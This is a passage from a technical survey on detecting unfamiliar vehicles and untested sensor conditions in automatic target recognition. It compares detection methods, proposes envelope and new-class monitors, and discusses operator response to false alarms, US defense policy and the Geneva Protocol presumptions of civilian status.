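With ImageNet as the known data, the classifier identified the right source of unfamiliar images 62.0% of the time, compared with 33.7% for a classifier given the combined scores of ten ordinary detectors. On CIFAR-10, the two were almost level at 71.3% and 70.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The best single detector reached 52.9%. Keeping several existing scores may therefore provide much of the benefit with less computation than running a diffusion model at several noise levels.

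None of these figures measures accuracy in telling semantic novelty from covariate shift. The types in the CIFAR-10 test were mirrored images, images with black pixels, images altered to fool a classifier, butterflies and handwritten digits. Mixing up butterflies and digits counts as an error, although both are new classes. Some types, such as the digits, may also be easy to identify for reasons that wouldn't apply to a HMMWV on grass.

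The small classifier also needs examples of each type. An ATR designer could train one on known vehicles at 30° and held-out vehicles at 15°, then test it on other vehicles and at another angle. If it works only for the vehicles it trained on, it has learned their appearance rather than what makes a vehicle new. A radar version would need a diffusion model trained on radar chips, and the feature measure would have to change if its network was trained on photographs.

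### Using names for objects outside the list

A vision-language model can supply some knowledge of what new classes look like, because it has trained on captioned pictures of many other objects. Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, use CLIP and a list of about 79,000 English nouns and adjectives, and the designer doesn't have to name the known classes:

1. Group the training images by appearance into 4,000 clusters.
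2. Find the word on the list that best matches each image.
3. Give each cluster the word that most of its images match. These words form the known list P.
4. Treat all the other words as the outside list N.
5. Compare each test image with both lists.

If h is the image's feature vector and t_w the vector for word w, both of length 1, the score is

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{w\in P}e^{h\cdot t_w/\tau}}{\sum_{w\in P}e^{h\cdot t_w/\tau}+\sum_{w\in N}e^{h\cdot t_w/\tau}}$$

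where τ controls how strongly the best matches dominate. A drawing of a dog may match "dog" less closely than a photograph does, but its score stays high if it matches the outside words even less. A new object gets a low score if one of those words fits it well.

The table gives averages over six sets of new classes. Only the known images change from row to row. The last column is the share of new images that pass when 95% of known images do.

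| Known images | AUROC | New images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 94.6% | 25.3% |
| Newly collected photographs | 92.7% | 31.9% |
| Sketches | 92.5% | 30.9% |
| Other renditions | 90.8% | 37.5% |
| Distorted photographs | 88.9% | 49.2% |
| Photographs chosen for difficulty | 86.8% | 42.6% |

These results are much better than those of the convolutional networks in *ImageNet-OOD* when the known images were drawings and renditions, though the sets of new classes differ. The CLIP network is also far larger and was trained on captioned images from the web, which include drawings. A sketch is therefore a change of conditions relative to ImageNet but may closely resemble images in CLIP's training data.

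Performance also depends on the word list. With a larger list of 270,000 words that lacked many of the ImageNet class names, AUROC on ordinary photographs fell to 92.9%. Adding the missing names brought it back to 94.1%. A general dictionary contains "tank" but probably not "T-72" or "ZSU-23/4", so a designer would have to write a list of vehicle names. The list would help only if CLIP could connect those names with what the sensor records.

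### Whether pretraining covers radar and thermal images

Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, tested that connection on driving images, about half thermal and half visible. An object detector first found everything that matched the word "vehicle". A vision-language model then named each object without training on the data.

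The models tested date from 2024, so the results are out of date. When the models could choose from a list of labels, GPT-4o was right 60.1% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.2%, though Claude reached 64.9% when it described the object's features first. CLIP scored 6.4%, about what guessing among the data set's 15 categories would give. The published figures don't measure rejection, and they combine thermal and visible images, so they don't show how much of the difficulty came from the thermal ones. CLIP's result is still a reason for caution about CoOD and ClusterMine, which both depend on CLIP, although ClusterMine uses a larger version.

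The object detector may be the more useful half of the system. Even when prompted with the wrong name, it could often draw a box around an unfamiliar vehicle, though with very low confidence. Finding a vehicle seems to need less specific knowledge than naming it.

The evidence that general pretraining falls short is stronger for radar. In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, ordinary DINOv2 features identified vehicles much less accurately than the radar versions. A designer could combine such radar features with several detector scores or with DART's prototypes, but none of the experiments above tested these combinations, so the designer would have to test the chosen one on held-out vehicles.

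### What each method assumes

| Method | Main assumption | Data behind the detection results | Does it hold for target images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on varied conditions | Images of every class are available in each condition, and the variation doesn't resemble a new class | Photographs | For sensor settings and weather, if the designers can collect the images. Riskier for changes of configuration. |
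| SCONE | Field images contain the new objects to expect later, and changed known objects stay closer to the training images than new ones do | Photographs, mainly CIFAR-10 | Doubtful for radar, where known vehicles at 30° scored about as low as new ones |
| Dual prototypes (DART) | Known and new objects arrive together, in sufficient numbers, under the same shift | Photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, with artificial distortions | Perhaps for video of busy areas. Unlikely for a few radar chips. |
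| Components (CoOD) | The sensor resolves the parts, and CLIP recognises them | ImageNet and bird photographs, drawings and generated images | Plausible for visible images at close range. Radar would need other parts. |
| Diffusion trajectories (DISC) | Examples of each type of shift are available for naming it | Photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, plus tables of numbers | Only after training on images from the same sensor, with held-out vehicles as examples |
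| ClusterMine | CLIP understands the images, and the word list includes the relevant objects | ImageNet photographs, drawings and distorted images | Possible for visible images with a list of vehicle names. Weak for radar. |

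## What the system and its operator do with each alarm

If an alarm reports only "unfamiliar input", the operator doesn't know what to do next. If the cause is a HMMWV among known tanks, the system should withhold the label on that vehicle and keep labelling the rest. But an untested radar angle puts every label in the scene in doubt, including those on vehicles that set off no alarm. The system may have to stop labelling until the aircraft flies a different path. Hodge and colleagues make a similar point about road signs. They recommend monitoring several things at once because a vehicle may need to handle a blurred sign differently from a type of sign it has never encountered.

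No image score reliably separates the two causes, but the sensor's own records often can. A practical design therefore has two monitors. An envelope monitor compares the recorded conditions with the validated envelope, without using the image, and a new-class monitor scores each image chip.

### Checking the conditions without the image

The envelope monitor is essentially a lookup table. Testers list the conditions under which they found the model acceptable, and the system checks each image's record against that list.

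| Condition | Where the value comes from | Example outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Depression angle | Navigation data and the direction of the beam | 30°, when tests ended at 17° |
| Range | Radar timing or a laser rangefinder | An infrared image from 3.0 km, when tests ended at 2.5 km |
| Sensor mode | Sensor settings | 1 m resolution, when tests used 0.3 m |
| Time | Clock | Sunrise, when tests covered midday and midnight |
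| Weather | Weather reports or onboard instruments | Heavy rain, when every test was dry |

The list has to contain combinations of values. If testers tried 30° in dry weather and 17° in rain, they have tested 30° and rain separately, but not together. A missing value should count as outside the envelope, because a missing weather report doesn't mean the weather is good.

Recorded values can also be misleading. The radar's depression angle is measured from the horizontal, so a vehicle on a 10° slope facing the radar presents roughly the surfaces it would show on flat ground at an angle 10° steeper. A terrain map can correct for much of this. Software can also record a wrong value, as in Hodge and colleagues' example of a module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. The recorded angle can sometimes be checked against the image. If several vehicles about 2 m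 high cast radar shadows 3.5 m long on flat ground, instead of the 6.5 m expected at 17°, the true angle is probably nearer 30°.

Safety engineers use a related concept, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions a system is meant to work in. Hodge and colleagues distinguish this domain from what the model has learned. For a sign detector built for European roads, a Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn another sign in the domain because of how the designers set up the training. The envelope should therefore be based on test results rather than the designers' intentions.

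The two monitors should also fail for different reasons. Hodge and colleagues call a detector built into the model a "filter" and one placed around it a "wrapper". A filter is efficient, but its performance depends on the model's. If a classifier's features don't distinguish two tanks, a new-class score computed from those features can't distinguish them either. The envelope monitor doesn't share that weakness, but it can't detect a new class at all.

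### The four combinations

| | New-class monitor: familiar | New-class monitor: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the envelope** | Report the label, with the error rate measured in testing. | Withhold the label on this object and send the chip to an analyst. Keep labelling the others. |
| **Outside the envelope** | Suspend labels, or mark them as untested. | Suspend labels, and don't report a new class on this evidence alone. |

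The label can still be wrong in the upper left cell, because neither monitor will flag a good decoy or a new tank that closely resembles a listed one.

An alarm in the upper right cell suggests a new class, but a known vehicle can also land there because of a change that nobody recorded. The system should therefore label the alarm "unidentified" rather than "new type". The analyst can then check for fuel drums or a partly hidden hull before deciding.

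The lower left cell is where an operator is most likely to trust a label too readily, because only the flight record is unusual. The new-class monitor hasn't flagged the chip, and the classifier has given it a label. But testers set the monitor's threshold on images from inside the envelope, and nobody has measured how often a high score goes with a wrong label outside it. In Inkawhich's radar experiment, the basic classifier rated random noise as more familiar than real known vehicles. If the operator can't wait for a second pass, Chow's rule may still favour using the labels, provided someone has a defensible estimate of the error rate.

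In the lower right cell, the changed conditions alone could explain the low score. The best response is to image the object again from inside the envelope, where the score has been tested.

How many labels the system should suspend depends on which condition is untested. An untested radar angle or mode affects the whole scene. Range to an infrared camera varies from object to object, so the system could suspend labels only for objects beyond 2.5 km. Fog may cover one valley and leave the next clear.

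### Changes that the records miss

Mud changes a vehicle's colour and how it warms in the sun, and a camouflage net hides its outline. A crew can add either one between two flights. The sensor's records won't show the change, so it can be detected only from the image, as with the ink marks that Anthony and colleagues studied.

An undiagnosed sensor fault is worse, because it affects every image while the records look normal and the envelope monitor raises no alarm. For example, a lens may slip out of focus, or a worn mounting may let the camera vibrate. In radar, a small error in the measured flight path can blur the whole image.

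Such faults do leave a pattern over time. Hodge and colleagues recommend watching for unusual single inputs and for shifts in the data as a whole, over both short and long periods. Their examples are a lighting failure in a warehouse, which is sudden, and the growth of plants around a farm robot, which is slow. One tool they mention for comparing whole groups of data is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F₀(s) be the share of validation images with a familiarity score of s or less, and Fₙ(s) the same share among the latest n images. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

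$$D_n=\max_s\,\lvert F_n(s)-F_0(s)\rvert$$

If the scores are normally distributed and a film of dirt on the lens lowers every score by half a standard deviation, a threshold that used to flag 5% of known vehicles will flag 13%. An operator could easily overlook that increase, but the test will usually detect the change. The largest gap between the old and new distributions is 0.20, and with 100 independent images and a large validation set, a gap above about 0.136 is significant at the 5% level. One new vehicle among the 100 can change the gap by at most 0.01, however strange it looks.

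Covariate shift tends to show up across many successive images, and semantic novelty in a single object. There are exceptions to both. A convoy of 30 trucks of an unlisted type is semantic novelty, but it could move the statistic as much as a dirty lens would. Fuel drums on one tank are covariate shift, but they affect only that tank. The test should count vehicles instead of frames, because successive video frames of the same vehicle aren't independent. A friendly vehicle of a listed type would help distinguish covariate shift from semantic novelty. If its score has dropped along with the others, the sensor or the weather is the more likely cause.

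The 5% level also produces a false alarm in about one batch in 20. A designer can require a larger gap before raising an alarm, but real faults will then take longer to detect. The designer can also have the detector adapt to the shift at run time, but the adapted system is no longer quite the one the testers approved.

If a shift persists, Hodge and colleagues recommend returning to the specification. The designers may have to retrain the model and the detector, then update the operational design domain and the safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe.

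### A thousand vehicles

In this example with made-up rates, 1,000 vehicles pass the sensor, and 20 of them belong to new classes. In familiar conditions, the new-class monitor flags 5% of the known vehicles and 65% of the new ones. In changed conditions, it flags 55% and 80%, because everything looks stranger. If testers reset the threshold for the changed conditions so that the monitor again flags only 5% of known vehicles, it flags 20% of the new ones.

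| | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions, same threshold | Changed conditions, threshold reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vehicles flagged | 49 | 539 | 49 |
| New vehicles flagged | 13 | 16 | 4 |
| Total alarms | 62 | 555 | 53 |
| New vehicles missed | 7 | 4 | 16 |
| Share of alarms that are new vehicles | 21% | 3% | 8% |

The middle column has the fewest missed vehicles, but it also has more flagged chips than the analysts can review. If they have time for 60 chips and pick them at random, they will see nearly all of the 13 flagged new vehicles in familiar conditions but only about two of the 16 in changed conditions. Resetting the threshold makes the workload manageable again, but the system then fails to flag most of the new vehicles.

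With an envelope monitor, the operator would get one alarm for the whole scene instead of 555 for single vehicles. Suspending recognition would also withdraw the labels on the 445 vehicles that raised no alarm, of which 441 are known and four are new vehicles the system missed. If the model mislabels 20% of the known ones, suspension prevents 92 wrong labels (88 on known vehicles and four on new ones) but also removes 353 correct labels.

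The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common new vehicles are. If 100 of the 1,000 vehicles were new, the monitor would raise 110 alarms in familiar conditions, 59% of them for new vehicles. Bray and Erteza (2021), in *Next-Gen SAR ATR*, list this dependence as a defect of an older recognition system at Sandia National Laboratories, whose identifier couldn't calculate confidence correctly without the ratio of targets to confusers. An operator rarely knows that ratio, so a display shouldn't present the probability of a new class as if it depended only on the image.

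### What false alarms do to operators

Human-factors researchers distinguish two habits that false alarms might damage. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on when it is silent.

In a 1995 laboratory study by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, students worked on one task while alarms of varying reliability interrupted them. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. Most of the others answered all of them or none. If analysts behaved like the majority, they would ignore nearly every alarm in the middle column of the table, but extending the result that far is speculative.

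In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley compared the effects of false alarms and misses. They had 32 students track a moving object on a screen while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a set of gauges. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance.

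Evidence from real work is more encouraging. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 collision alerts at US air traffic control centres, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true alerts or reacted to them later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could follow the traffic on their own displays, so they didn't depend on the alert to notice a conflict.

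None of these studies involved target recognition, and the field study compared centres without assigning false alert rates at random. Still, the contrast suggests that false alarms do less harm when operators can quickly check them against something else. For an ATR display, that means showing the chip, the condition outside the envelope and the nearest known classes next to the alarm. An analyst can judge an alarm in seconds from "30°, tested to 17°", but not from a familiarity score alone.

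### What official texts require

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes unarmed platforms, so ATR software that only labels images on an unarmed surveillance aircraft may fall outside it. Four of its requirements bear on alarms:

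- A weapon must complete an engagement within limits of time, area and other relevant conditions that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.
- The operator's interface must give transparent feedback on the status of the system.
- The military departments must provide for monitoring that identifies when a change in the design or the operational environment calls for more testing.
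- An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its intended environment or target set changes so much that it falls outside the approval. Exemptions apply to some uses, such as certain supervised defensive systems.

The engagement rule comes close to requiring an envelope monitor, since a weapon can't keep within an environmental limit unless something checks the environment. But the rule's limit is the one the commander intends, which may be wider than the conditions the testers have covered. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that the 2012 version limited only the duration of an engagement, and that the new wording adds geography and leaves room for other constraints. He also notes that the standard for testing is now softer, since testing once had to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

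None of the four requirements mentions new classes or specifies what a weapon should do with an object it can't identify. A programme office could meet the monitoring requirement by reviewing reports from the field, without any alarm in the weapon itself. The requirements also don't set an acceptable error rate. The directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for issuing guidance on testing AI in these weapons.

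The 2023 text may soon be out of date, if it isn't already. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says the update was still pending on 24 July. The deadline was 3 September, so anyone who relies on the 2023 text should check whether a new version has replaced it.

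In *Known Unknowns*, a 2021 report from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Arthur Holland Michel argues that battlefields will always vary more than the data used to build and test a system. People can therefore foresee that the resulting failures will happen but cannot predict each one. The report supports the case for monitoring, but as research it is not binding.

Civil aviation guidance is more specific. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to design systems that monitor whether their inputs stay within the specified operating limits and report the result to the user. The check covers both the range and the distribution of the input parameters, which corresponds fairly well to an envelope monitor combined with an image score. Applicants choose the detector and threshold. The guidance applies to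 civil aircraft and air traffic systems, not to weapons.

These texts give a designer reasons to build monitors but don't specify how well the monitors must work. Hodge and colleagues suggest including this in the system's own requirements, as a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate. A tester can check a requirement such as "passes at most 20% of held-out vehicles when it passes 95% of known ones." Hodge and colleagues also warn against treating such a figure as proof of safety, because an unfamiliar input can be harmless and a familiar one can be dangerous.

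### Unidentified does not mean hostile or harmless

A withheld label means only that the system has not identified the vehicle's type. The HMMWV outside the class list could belong to either army, and an unlisted truck could carry ammunition or flour. Even a correct label doesn't show which army a vehicle belongs to, since both sides in the war in Ukraine operate T-72s.

The wording on the display can mislead an operator about what the network has detected. Bray and Erteza describe a network trained to separate nine MSTAR vehicle types, labelled "target", from natural clutter. When they tested it on the tenth type, the D7 bulldozer, it classified all 274 images as "target". This was the right result for a stage that should pass every vehicle on to the identifier. But an operator who saw "target" next to a bulldozer could think the network had classified it as military, when it had only separated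 it from clutter. The label "unidentified vehicle" would be more accurate.

Article 50 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires that a person be considered a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, when there is doubt about whether they are being used for military action. That presumption would cover a family car but not an armoured carrier, and a rejected label leaves open which of the two the object is. In either case, Article 50 covers the people inside if their status is in doubt. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives aren't civilian.

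The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Under the US Law of War Manual, as revised in July 2023, commanders are to presume that persons and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A rejected label does not indicate that. Other evidence might, such as seeing the vehicle fire, and an operator can act on that evidence even if the system never identifies the vehicle's type. Without such evidence, the alarm is a reason to look again with another sensor or from an angle inside the envelope.
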